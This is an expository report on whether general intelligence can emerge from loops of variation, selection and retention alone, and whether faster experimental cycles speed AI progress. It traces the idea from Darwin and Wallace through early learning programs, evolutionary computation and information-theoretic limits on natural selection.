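# Whether intelligence can arise from iteration and feedback alone, and whether faster iteration speeds AI progress

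## The two questions and the loop they share

Natural selection changes populations of organisms because some inherited traits help organisms survive and reproduce. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace published the idea in 1858. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a cycle in which organisms vary, the struggle for existence stops many of them from breeding, those that breed pass on their traits, and the next generation starts from those traits. Over a very long time, this cycle produced human intelligence without anyone planning it.

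Machine learning, the branch of computing behind today's artificial intelligence (AI), also works by repetition. A program produces an output, a measurement shows how good the output was, and the program is adjusted in response. The people who build these programs also work in a cycle, in which they propose a change, run an experiment, and keep the change if the results improve.

This report covers two questions about loops of variation, testing and retention. The first is whether such a loop can produce general intelligence without any foresight. The second is whether AI systems improve faster when people or machines run these loops faster.

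The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A blind loop might produce intelligence after a billion years, yet running it faster might not help, because the slow step may be the test itself. A grower who crosses apple trees twice as often learns nothing more until the trees bear fruit. Faster experiments could also speed up AI progress even if blind variation could never produce a mind, since researchers usually have reasons for the experiments they choose.

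### Intelligence, iteration and feedback

No definition of intelligence has won wide agreement. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reviews six candidates, among them IQ scores, learning efficiency and the ability to predict. A convenient working definition is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which Legg and Hutter reached in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) by looking for features common to many earlier definitions. The wide range makes intelligence general, so a program that plays only chess scores low, however well it plays. The definition covers performance and does not address consciousness. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) rejects the suggestion that the definition should include limits on time and other resources, so a system that needs enormous computation to reach its goals counts as no less intelligent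 than one that needs little.

Iteration here means repeating a cycle in which each round starts from the result of the last. Feedback is a test result that changes what the loop tries or keeps next. The evaluator is whatever scores the variants, such as survival, the rules of a game, a suite of software tests or a human judge.

In 1970, the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect their rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) extends these conditions beyond breeding populations: a system's features must vary, some of its states must last longer than others, and each new state must be about as durable as the recent ones, a condition Arthur calls memory. A single lottery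 ticket can meet all three without a population or reproduction if its owner keeps the right numbers and redraws the wrong ones.

Arthur also lists processes that repeat a step many times without accumulating improvements. Random search generates and tests variants but keeps nothing from one try to the next. In genetic drift, neutral variants are inherited and spread by luck, without any test. A stack of increasingly fine sieves sorts gravel by size but never makes new gravel. These examples show that iteration alone is not enough to produce intelligence.

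Meeting the conditions does not guarantee progress either. If each of two variants spreads only when it is the rarer one, selection brings the population to a stable mixture and keeps it there.

In biology, fitness is the quantity that selection acts on. If it meant the number of offspring an organism left, then "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing. Many philosophers of biology therefore treat fitness as a propensity to leave offspring, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*. Just as a glass can be fragile and never break, an organism can be fit and die in an accident before it reproduces. In computing, fitness is usually a score that a programmer has decided to compute, and that decision is one way for human knowledge to enter a loop that otherwise looks blind.

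### What "alone" could exclude

The claim that intelligence can arise from iteration and feedback alone is stronger or weaker depending on what "alone" rules out.

Darwin's theory excludes foresight. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* recounts the biologist Richard Dawkins's contrast between a watch, whose makers had its purpose in mind, and a living organ, which had no such maker. Built-in knowledge is harder to exclude, because someone has to choose what may vary in a program and what earns a high score. A program trained on human writing starts with much more built-in knowledge than that.

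The feedback comes from a rich environment, so excluding the environment entirely would leave no test. How rich it is also matters, because survival among predators, rivals and changing weather tests many abilities at once, while a board game tests few.

Selection cannot have built the first thing able to copy itself, because selection needs copying to begin. In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Dawkins (1986) accepted that the basic ingredients must have arisen spontaneously on the early Earth before cumulative selection could start. Engineers can skip this step because computers already copy data.

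Memory cannot be excluded, because it is part of the loop. Compute, the amount of calculation available, affects how practical the loop is. A loop that needed a planet's worth of trials to succeed would still settle the sufficiency question, but an engineer could do little with it. The most useful reading of "alone" therefore rules out foresight and detailed knowledge of the solution, and allows a replicator, a memory and an environment. It sets no limit on compute, but takes into account how much the loop needs.

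### The weasel program

Dawkins wrote a small program in the 1980s to show what retention adds to random variation. Its target was a 28-character line from *Hamlet*, METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL. Each character can be any of 27 symbols (the capital letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰. A computer that had typed ten million random strings a second since the beginning of the universe would have produced about 4 × 10²⁴, a negligible fraction of the total.

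Dawkins's program started from one random string and copied it many times with occasional random errors. It compared every copy with the target phrase, kept the closest one, however slight the improvement, and copied that one. Three runs reached the phrase in 43, 64 and 41 generations. Unlike a monkey typing at random, the program began each round from the best result of the round before.

Arthur works out a simpler version exactly. It uses a lock with 23 wheels, one for each letter of the phrase without its spaces. Each wheel has 26 letters, and someone spins the wheels once a second.

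| Rule for the search | Expected number of spins | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 letters must come right in the same spin | 26²³ | about 10²⁵ years |
| A correct wheel locks, but only in order from left to right | about 23 × 26 = 598 | about 10 minutes |
| A correct wheel locks, in any order | about (ln 23 + 0.577) × 26 = 97 | about a minute and a half |

Each added letter multiplies the wait by 26 in the first row but adds only 26 seconds in the second. The third row is faster still because all the unsolved wheels are searched at the same time. Extra searchers barely help the random method, since a billion of them making a billion tries each could expect to find a string of only about 12 letters. But retention has to be fairly reliable. When Arthur lets correct wheels slip, the search becomes effectively random again above a threshold rate of slippage.

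The weasel program leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because its programmer supplied the target in advance and every comparison uses it. Werner Gitt and Carl Wieland objected in 1998 that intelligence had set the target sentence. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Claim CF011.1* replies that Dawkins offered the program as a demonstration of cumulative selection, not as a model of evolution as a whole. That is a fair reading of the book, in which Dawkins called the program misleading in one respect, because evolution has no distant goal and selects only for present survival and reproduction. But on that reading, the program shows only that keeping improvements can make a hopeless search easy if a helpful score already exists. It is no evidence about where such a score would come from for intelligence.

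The score also makes the search easier by giving partial credit. If the evaluator reported only whether the whole phrase was right, every copy would tie at zero, and the program would again have to search some 10⁴⁰ strings without guidance. Most real problems lie between these extremes. Arthur illustrates the difficulty with a word puzzle. Turning HEAD into TAIL takes four letter changes if any string is allowed in between, but five if every step must be a real word (HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL), and for other pairs of words there may be no such route at all. Organisms evolve under the stricter rule, because every intermediate form has to be able to live.

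### Cycles, information and proposals

Three quantities govern how fast a loop makes progress. One is the number of cycles per unit of time. Another is the information gained per cycle, meaning how much a test reveals about which variants are better; mathematicians have derived limits on how much a generation of selection can supply. The remaining one is the quality of the proposals, meaning how often the variants include an improvement and how large it is. Information and proposals together determine the average gain per cycle, so that

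progress per month = cycles per month × average gain per cycle.

Suppose a research team completes 10 cycles a month and gains an average of half a point on some benchmark from each, for a total of 5 points. Doubling the cycles to 20 would raise the monthly gain to 10 points if the average gain per cycle stayed the same. If the average gain were zero, extra cycles wouldn't help. Progress could even slow if the team reached 20 cycles by cutting its tests short. If the average gain then fell to 0.2 points, the team would gain only 4 points a month.

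Plant and animal breeders have used a formula of this kind for a long time. The breeder's equation, as *Beautiful and delicious mutants* presents it, is

ΔR = i × r × σ_A ÷ L.

Here ΔR is the genetic gain per unit of time, i is how strictly the breeder selects, r is the accuracy of the selection, σ_A is the useful genetic variation among the candidates, and L is the length of a cycle. Accuracy corresponds to information, and variation corresponds roughly to the quality of the proposals. If r is zero, ΔR is zero at any speed. If i, r and σ_A stay fixed, halving L doubles ΔR.

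Faster cycles can speed up progress less than proportionally, because the gain per cycle seldom stays fixed. French dairy breeders began using genomic evaluation in 2009, which let them judge a very young bull from its DNA instead of waiting for data on its offspring. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* (Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues, 2019) compared bulls born before and after the change. In the Holstein breed, the interval between generations halved, but the yearly gain in an index of overall merit rose only 33%, from 7.77 to 10.31 points, so each generation gained about a third less than before. In two other breeds, intervals were 1.7 and 1.9 times shorter and yearly gains rose 50% and 71%, so the gain per generation fell by only about a tenth. Inbreeding among Holsteins, measured from pedigrees, also rose faster, from 0.088 to 0.49 percentage points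 a year, and inbreeding reduces the genetic variation that later cycles need. The comparison does not isolate the effect of cycle time, because the DNA tests also changed the accuracy of selection and the number of candidates.

Simulations can hold the number of cycles constant. In *Optimization of recurrent rapid cycle breeding in maize*, 30 cycles with 100 plant lines selected in each produced a gain of 3.63 genetic standard deviations without new measurements of the crosses and 8.45 with them. *Strategies of preserving genetic diversity while maximizing genetic response* (Li, Kaur and colleagues, 2022), which simulates lentil breeding, gives a reason for such differences. When breeders choose parents earlier, the candidates become more distant from the plants whose measured performance underlies the predictions, so the model that evaluates them goes out of date. In the simulation, measuring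 50 additional plant families in the field raised both the accuracy of the predictions and the yearly gain.

### The same loop in machine learning

In 1950, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, compared building a learning machine to evolution. Today's systems mostly learn by a method that generates better candidate changes than random mutation does.

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of them. To train the model, engineers define a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient measures how a small change to each parameter would alter the loss, and gradient descent changes every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, s, and its loss is (s − 3)². If s starts at 0, the loss is 9 and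 the gradient is −6. With a step size of 0.1, the first update moves s to 0.6, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next update moves s to 1.08, and the loss falls to about 3.69.

Blind variation would have tried a step in either direction and used the score to tell which one worked. This is a small disadvantage with one parameter but a large one with billions, because a score is a single number, while the gradient shows how to adjust each parameter. Arthur counts gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection but grants that its variation is biased, and compares it to selective breeding. Because of that bias, its successes are weak evidence that a blind loop would do as well. However, gradient descent doesn't look ahead either, since it uses only the slope at the current position.

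A language model predicts text one small piece at a time. In pretraining, the first stage, it learns to predict a large body of mostly human writing, and so takes in much of what people have written about the world. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The system tries answers or actions, an evaluator scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored higher. This is closer to natural selection than pretraining is, since the evaluator scores attempts without supplying the right answer, but the attempts come from a system that human text has already shaped. The heise online article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers that year's international scientific assessment of AI, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, the work that follows initial training.

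All of these stages use compute, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. More compute can shorten a cycle or allow more experiments to run in parallel. These uses are not interchangeable, because parallel experiments can't build on each other's results. Ten experiments run one after another, each taking a tenth of a week, give as many results in a week as ten week-long experiments run in parallel, and each can start from the best result so far.

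## From Darwin to the first learning programs, 1859 to 1975

### Darwin and Wallace on the human mind

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) contains almost nothing about human beings. He applied his theory to them in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he argued that mental powers vary between people and that the variations tend to pass from parent to child. If those powers mattered to the survival of early humans, natural selection would have improved them, just as it improves an animal's teeth or fur. Darwin also held that the human mind differs from the minds of other mammals in degree and not in kind, a difference that many small steps could produce.

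By then Wallace disagreed, although he had extended natural selection to humans in his 1864 paper *The Origin of Human Races and the Antiquity of Man*. In March 1869, while waiting to read a new article by Wallace, Darwin wrote in the letter *To A. R. Wallace* that he hoped Wallace had "not murdered too completely your own & my child".

Wallace set out his doubts fully in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He began from a principle that Darwin shared, that selection keeps a change only if it is useful at the time and makes an organ only as good as the struggle for existence requires. He gave relative brain sizes of 10 for the great apes, 26 for "savages" and 32 for "civilized man". Yet he thought that a hunting people needed little more intelligence than a wolf pack and had no use for the capacity for geometry or abstract thought, so a brain slightly larger than a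 gorilla's would have been enough. Wallace concluded that a superior intelligence had prepared the human brain in advance, guiding human development as breeders guide cattle.

Wallace's premise about hunting peoples was a Victorian prejudice. He supported it by comparing their hunting with that of jaguars and by wrongly claiming that their languages had no words for abstract ideas. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright found another fault in Wallace's argument in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870). He argued that one useful ability brings with it others that selection never favoured. Some caged birds with little song of their own learn the songs of other species. Human singing may likewise need only the abilities that expressive speech already uses. By the same reasoning, people could have become able to do geometry by becoming good at something more immediately useful. This defeats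 Wallace's inference, although it doesn't prove that selection produced the mind.

### Turing's child machine

In a 1948 research report, Turing first wrote about evolution as a way to search for a learning machine. *Digital Genesis* (2015) notes that the director of his laboratory at the time was Sir Charles Galton Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandson. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gave the idea a practical motive. Turing guessed that a machine would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage to pass for a person in conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would have needed fifty years to fill that storage, even if they discarded nothing.

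He proposed to write a program for a child's mind instead, and then to educate it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt. The experimenter would therefore teach one, see how well it learned, try another and compare. Turing matched the parts of this procedure to the parts of evolution:

| Evolution | Turing's procedure |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
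| Mutation | Changes to the child machine |
| Natural selection | Judgment of the experimenter |

Turing expected the procedure to be faster than evolution for two reasons. Survival is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an intelligent experimenter should be able to measure it sooner. The experimenter can also choose the mutations, and someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing's speed-up therefore depends on foresight, which Darwin's theory excludes.

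Teaching each machine was a smaller loop inside this one. Rewards made the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments made it less likely. Turing saw that this loop carries little information, because a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child who had to learn a poem by guessing and would be very sore by the end if every wrong guess brought a blow. Turing therefore wanted the teacher also to be able to give the machine instructions in a language. He had built one child machine and taught it a few things, but considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

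### Ashby and Campbell on selection as a source of knowledge

Turing's experimenter had to judge every machine. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could do most of the selecting itself. He equated intelligence with the power of appropriate selection, since solving a problem means picking a right answer out of many possible ones. A machine that generates possibilities and stops at the first that meets a stated condition is also selecting. Its designer has to supply the condition but needn't know the answer, so the machine can select more than its designer did, much as a crane lifts more than its driver could.

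This search can take too long. *Design for a Brain* illustrates the problem with a thousand wheels like those of Arthur's lock, each with an even chance of stopping at the right letter. Solving the lock takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds if every wheel must be right in the same round, but only about 11 if each wheel stays in place once it is right. Ashby's amplifier is therefore practical only if the machine can recognise part of a solution. The American computer scientist Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), praised Ashby's discussion of search but was unimpressed by "ultrastability", Ashby's term for a system that keeps changing its own settings until its essential variables stay within safe limits. To Minsky, this seemed little more than searching until something stops the search.

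In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that all genuine gains in knowledge rest on blind variation and selective retention. The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a means of preserving the ones selected. Variation can be blind without being random. A radar beam that sweeps the whole horizon follows a regular path, but it is blind in Campbell's sense because nothing steers it towards the ships.

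A person who sees where the food is and walks straight to it seems to be a counterexample. Campbell answered that sight is a shortcut that evolution discovered through blind search. He added that such shortcuts contain their own blind search. A thinker tries out ideas in the head, where a mistake does less harm than it would in the world. On this view, the skill of Turing's experimenter is a store of results from earlier trials, and all intelligence comes from the loop. The thesis is hard to test, because its defenders can trace any apparent foresight to some earlier search that nobody observed. Engineers also can't use it to estimate how long a search without the shortcuts would take.

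### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, tested a nearly blind search during a summer at IBM. The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* reported the results, which he published in an IBM journal in January 1958. He reasoned that for a computer to translate languages or direct an organisation, programmers would have to either reduce those activities to an exact science or build a machine that could do things without precise instructions.

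He used an IBM 704 to simulate a very simple computer called Herman, together with a "teacher" that checked its answers and a "learner" that revised its programs. Each program had 64 instructions, which were random at first. One task was to compute the AND of two bits (1 if both are 1, otherwise 0) and store the answer at a given place in memory. Whenever a program succeeded, the learner raised the standing of each of its instructions, which made them more likely to appear at the same locations in later programs.

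The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but according to Minsky it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Friedberg himself was dissatisfied with how it had solved them. He told The Harvard Crimson that he was as close to his ultimate goals as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

Friedberg's learner did worse than random guessing even though it used feedback. Minsky attributed this partly to what he called the mesa phenomenon, after the flat-topped hills. In a difficult problem, a small change usually makes either no difference to performance or a very large one. Altering an instruction that the program never reaches does nothing, while altering the one that stores the answer makes the program fail. Friedberg's learner changed one instruction at a time, so most of its tests showed no change in performance. A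 random guesser draws a completely new program each time, which at least avoids testing near-copies of the last failure.

Minsky pointed out that a machine that can always tell which of two attempts is better still does no better than trying every possibility, unless it can also choose new attempts that resemble the good ones in a relevant respect. The no-free-lunch theorems later expressed this limitation mathematically. If there is a smooth numerical score, the machine can climb it by small steps, and the work of finding the uphill direction grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Minsky thought that the main difficulty in really hard problems was finding any significant peak at all, and that getting stuck on a low one was a lesser difficulty.

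He also blamed the way the learner distributed credit. If a million decisions go into winning a chess game, a machine can give each a millionth of the credit, but that works only if the decisions are nearly independent. Instructions in a program depend on each other. An instruction that fetches a number, for example, is useful only if a later one uses it, so credit should go to groups of instructions that work together.

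In *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) revised the machine, compared it with versions that lacked the scoring mechanism, and concluded that grading individual instructions can help. Minsky later disagreed. Even with the changes and some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine still did slightly worse than chance. He argued that each improvement had only enlarged the steps of the search and so brought it closer to random guessing. His objection is convincing, because a machine that does worse than chance gives little evidence of learning.

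Both sides reported that dividing a problem into parts worked, for the same reason that keeping the correct wheels does. If each part takes 300,000 attempts on average, two parts take 600,000 when the machine can check each separately, but 90 billion when it learns nothing until both are right. Minsky noted that the successful demonstration used no reinforcement. People had also decided where to divide the problem. Minsky thought that any learning system would need a graded series of problems, each solvable with methods learned on the ones before. Otherwise, it would have to start with advanced abilities or rely on "the fantastic exploratory processes found perhaps only in the history of organic evolution". He added that even evolution must have acquired specialised machinery early on to keep useful groups of genes together.

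### Samuel's checkers player

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, gave his checkers program much more to start with: the rules of the game, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter. He did not specify how much each feature counted, or even whether it was good or bad. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) reports that the program learned to play better than Samuel after 8 or 10 hours of machine time.

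The program judged a position by a weighted sum of such features, for instance how many moves each side had available and who controlled the centre of the board. Learning meant adjusting the weights. A complete search of checkers involves some 10⁴⁰ move choices, and waiting for the end of each game would have given the program one result for dozens of decisions. Samuel found a way to get feedback at every move, which Minsky describes:

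1. The program scores the current position directly from its features.
2. It looks several moves ahead, scores the positions it could reach, and works back on the assumption that each player picks the move that is best for their own side.
3. It compares the two scores. If the direct score is 10 and the look-ahead gives 6, the direct score was probably too high.
4. Over many moves, it lowers the weights of features that tend to favour positions it has overrated, and raises the weights of those that favour positions it has underrated.

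The look-ahead score can be wrong, since it uses the same weights, but it tends to be more accurate because it includes captures and threats that the direct score misses. Samuel also kept the weight for having more pieces than the opponent constant, which stopped the program from drifting towards weights that made the two scores match but had nothing to do with winning.

He built a second loop around this. One copy of the program, Alpha, changed its weights while playing against another copy, Beta, whose weights stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights and the contest continued. If Alpha lost repeatedly, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically to move it to a different part of the search. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program, also learned by playing against itself, but without a human-written list of features.

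Minsky considered Samuel's program the outstanding game player of its time, and put it at the level of an average human. He credited its success to many ingenious design details. That supports Turing's expectation that an experimenter can speed up the process. The program's success is weak evidence for blind search, however, because Samuel had reduced playing checkers to finding a few dozen numbers.

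### Fogel's evolving machines

The American engineer Lawrence Fogel wanted evolution to produce the structure of a solution as well as its numerical values. He considered prediction essential to intelligence, so he set out to evolve machines that predict. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, dates the method to 1964. The method searches among finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states. The symbol a machine reads and its current state determine which symbol it outputs and which state it enters next.

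Fogel gave a small population of these machines a sequence of symbols and scored each one by how often its output matched the next symbol. Every machine then produced an offspring with a random change: a different output, a different transition, a different starting state, or a state added or removed. The better-scoring half of the parents and offspring survived. After some rounds, the best machine predicted the symbol that would follow the sequence, the program added the actual symbol to the sequence, and the cycle resumed.

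In the repeating sequence 0, 0, 1, a machine with one state can learn that 1 is always followed by 0, but it cannot distinguish the first 0 from the second, so it can predict at most two out of three symbols correctly. A second state can record which 0 has just passed, which makes every prediction correct. Because the score gives partial credit, the simpler machine can survive until a better one evolves.

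Fogel's group also evolved machines to predict whether each successive whole number was prime. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and the population settled on a machine with a single state that always predicted "not prime". Of the first thousand whole numbers, 168 are prime, so this answer is right about 83% of the time and scored well. To get anything more interesting, the experimenters had to give more weight to correct predictions of primes.

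### Holland's genetic algorithm

John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gave recombination a central place in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). His genetic algorithm represents each candidate solution as a string, usually of 0s and 1s. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Create a population of random strings.
2. Score every string.
3. Choose parents at random, with chances proportional to their scores.
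4. Cut two parents at the same randomly chosen point and exchange the pieces after the cut. This is called crossover.
5. Occasionally flip a bit at random, which is mutation.
6. Replace the old population with the offspring and return to step 2.

For example, if the score is the number of 1s and the population is 111010, 010011, 100100 and 000100, the scores are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first string therefore has a 40% chance of selection at each draw, and the last has 10%. If the first two strings cross after the third bit, their offspring are 111011 and 010010, with scores of 5 and 2. The first offspring scores higher than either parent, and a single mutation of its fourth bit would produce 111111, which has the highest possible score.

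Holland explained why this could work by following patterns instead of whole strings. Let m be the number of strings that contain a pattern, f their average score, f̄ the average score of the population, and d an upper limit on the chance that crossover or mutation breaks the pattern. Then

expected copies in the next round ≥ m × (f ÷ f̄) × (1 − d).

In the example, only 111010 has a 1 in both of the first two places. Its score is 4 and the population average is 2.5, so selection alone gives an expected 1.6 copies. Only one of the five possible cuts separates those two places, so if every pair of parents crosses and no bit mutates, the expected number is at least 1.28. The same string also has a 1 in the first and fifth places, but four of the five cuts separate those, so the lower bound falls to 0.32.

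The formula thus favours short patterns with above-average scores. This partly answers Minsky's problem of credit, because bits that lie close together can earn credit as a group. But someone has to put the bits that work together near each other in the string. The inequality also covers only one generation at a time and doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find the best string.

Friedberg's instructions could express any program that fitted into 64 lines, which made them the most general of these representations but also the hardest to search. Samuel, Fogel and Holland used narrower representations in which a small change could bring a small, measurable improvement. The loop worked where people had supplied such a representation and a graded score, but none of the resulting programs was intelligent outside its own task. Few researchers were attempting more. According to *Digital Genesis*,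 most of the work from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s treated evolution as a practical tool for optimisation.

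## What mathematics says selection can learn, from 1961 on

Friedberg, Samuel, Fogel and Holland found by experiment which loops worked on which tasks. Other researchers looked for general limits on how much information selection can supply in a generation and on which problems it can solve in a reasonable number of generations.

### Speed limits on evolution

The Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early estimate of how much information selection supplies in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured genetic information by how unlikely a set of genes would be to arise by chance, so a set with a probability of 1 in 2ᵇ carries b bits. Suppose one organism in 1,024 has a useful gene. If every organism leaves two offspring, half of all offspring die, and none of the dead carry the gene, then the share of organisms with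 the gene doubles each generation. After 10 generations the whole population has it, and selection has supplied 10 bits, one per generation.

Selection is usually weaker than that. Kimura showed that the rate is proportional to the substitutional load, L, which is the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones:

bits per generation = L ÷ ln 2.

With Kimura's value of 0.199 for L, the rate is about 0.29 bits per generation. At one generation a year, 500 million years would give about 1.4 × 10⁸ bits, which agrees with his estimate of roughly 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian period.

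The British physicist David MacKay found a far higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. In his 1999 model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

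With G = 10⁸, random genomes have 50 million good bits on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Selecting the better half raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 good bits. An asexual population could gain as much in the first round, but after some rounds it would consist of near-copies of its best member, with little variation left to select from. Mixing genomes maintains variation by producing new combinations.

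In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) rejects MacKay's result and defends his own limit, published in 1995. He counts only information that shows in organisms' traits. If one species has equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members and another has only blue-eyed ones, the second has one more bit. On this measure, a species whose pairs have N offspring on average can gain at most about log₂(N ÷ 2) bits per generation over the long term, or one bit if N is 4. Worden concludes that the human brain has acquired very little new design information in the past two million years. At 20 years per generation, one bit per generation would add up to 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes.

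His main objection is that fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all its enzymes, so their contributions multiply, and a protein's shape depends on its amino acids in a very complicated way. The multiplication point is weaker than it looks, because the organism with the highest product also has the highest sum of logarithms, so selecting the fitter half picks the same survivors either way. The protein example is more serious, because when the value of one change depends on many others, mixing two good genomes can produce a bad one.

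Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit that explains much of the disagreement. They define information as the distance between the outcomes that selection makes likely and those that chance alone would make likely. The gain per generation is then at most

k × N × C,

where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies within the population, and k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. This is about N times higher than the early limits. Kimura and Worden had worked with models that left out chance, which in effect assume strong selection. If only carriers of a gene can breed, the gene takes over in one generation, and each unit of C yields just one bit. Weak selection on many genes at once can yield up to N bits for the same cost.

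For humans, Hledík and colleagues take N as 10,000 and C as 0.03, which gives 2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation. A million generations could then supply 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. They think selection is unlikely to have supplied that much, because some of it was probably strong and some probably reversed earlier changes.

The number of generations selection would need depends heavily on which limit applies. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) roughly estimates that selection has created at least 49 megabytes of information in the human genome, or about 3.9 × 10⁸ bits. Accumulating that much would take about 390 million generations at one bit per generation, but only about 650,000 at 600 bits per generation. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, an essay on a forum for discussing AI, argued that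 a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, but a later addendum reports simulations that did not match this limit. The one-bit limit holds only for particular models. None of these limits measures intelligence, since the same number of bits can describe a better brain or a better immune system.

### Hinton and Nowlan's learning organisms

In MacKay's model, every good bit raises fitness. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, studied the opposite extreme. Each of their organisms has a neural network with 20 possible connections, and only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways of connecting it is useful. A network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none.

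The model works as follows:

1. Each organism has 20 genes, one per connection. A gene can be 1 (connection present), 0 (connection absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets by learning).
2. The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, on average, half of the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0.
3. Each organism has 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it sets its switches at random, and it stops if it finds the useful network.
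4. An organism's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to 1 + 19n ÷ 1,000, where n is the number of trials it had left when it succeeded. One that never succeeds has a weight of 1, and one born with the useful network has a weight of 20.
5. Two parents combine their genes to make each child. The child inherits the ? genes as they were, without the settings that its parents learned.

An organism can succeed only if none of its 1s and 0s is wrong. Each gene has a three-in-four chance of not being wrong, and (3/4)²⁰ is about 0.3%, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms have any chance at all. For those organisms, the number of switches left to learn matters a great deal:

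| Switches left to learn | Chance of success per trial | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average parenting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | already correct | 100% | 20 |

Without learning, only the last row would have a weight above 1, so selection could not favor organisms that were partly correct. With learning, each additional correct gene shortens the search and leaves more trials over, so the weight rises gradually with the number of correct genes. In the simulation, correct genes spread through the population and wrong ones disappeared, after far fewer organisms than the million or so that a blind search would need. The last few ? genes hardly declined, because an organism can learn a few settings almost immediately. The American psychologist James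 Mark Baldwin had proposed in 1896 that learning could guide evolution in this way, and biologists call it the Baldwin effect.

Evolution without learning never solved the problem in Hinton and Nowlan's simulations. Even if an organism got the right combination of genes by luck, it would mate with one that had different genes, and their children would lose the combination. On average, a perfect organism had less than one perfect child without learning and more than one with it.

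The search still needs many trials. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each make a million in a single generation, nearly as many as there are possible networks. But a trial within a lifetime takes far less time and energy than producing another organism. Learning is a fast loop inside the slower loop of evolution, and evolution only has to preserve the parts that make learning quicker.

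Organisms in the model must also be able to recognise the useful network when they find it. Hinton and Nowlan noted that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin, so the inner loop needs its own evaluator. They added that the effect matters only in landscapes that are hard to search without learning, and that nobody knew how common these are in nature.

Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, evolved networks that had to recognise patterns, and found that evolution was fastest with an intermediate amount of learning and slow with none or too much. The table suggests why too much learning slows evolution. If each organism had a million trials instead of a thousand, one with ten unset switches would do almost as well as a perfect one, so selection would only weakly favour the perfect one.

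### The no-free-lunch theorems and the argument from design

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), David Wolpert and William Macready proved a general version of Minsky's point that comparing attempts is not enough to beat exhaustive search. They compared search methods that never test the same candidate twice, and averaged the results over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂,

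Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂).

The sum runs over all scoring functions f, and P is the probability that m tests produce the list of scores d. Both sides are equal for every possible list, so no method is better than another on average across all scoring functions.

A small case shows why. With three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. Any two candidates both score 0 in two of the eight, so every method that tests two different candidates finds a 1 in the other six. Using the first result to choose the second test doesn't help, because the first score carries no information about the others.

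The same reasoning applies to Hinton and Nowlan's problem if the useful network is equally likely to be any of the 1,048,576. Every method that never tries the same network twice then needs about 524,000 trials on average, so learning organisms need at least as many trials on average as a search that checks the networks in order.

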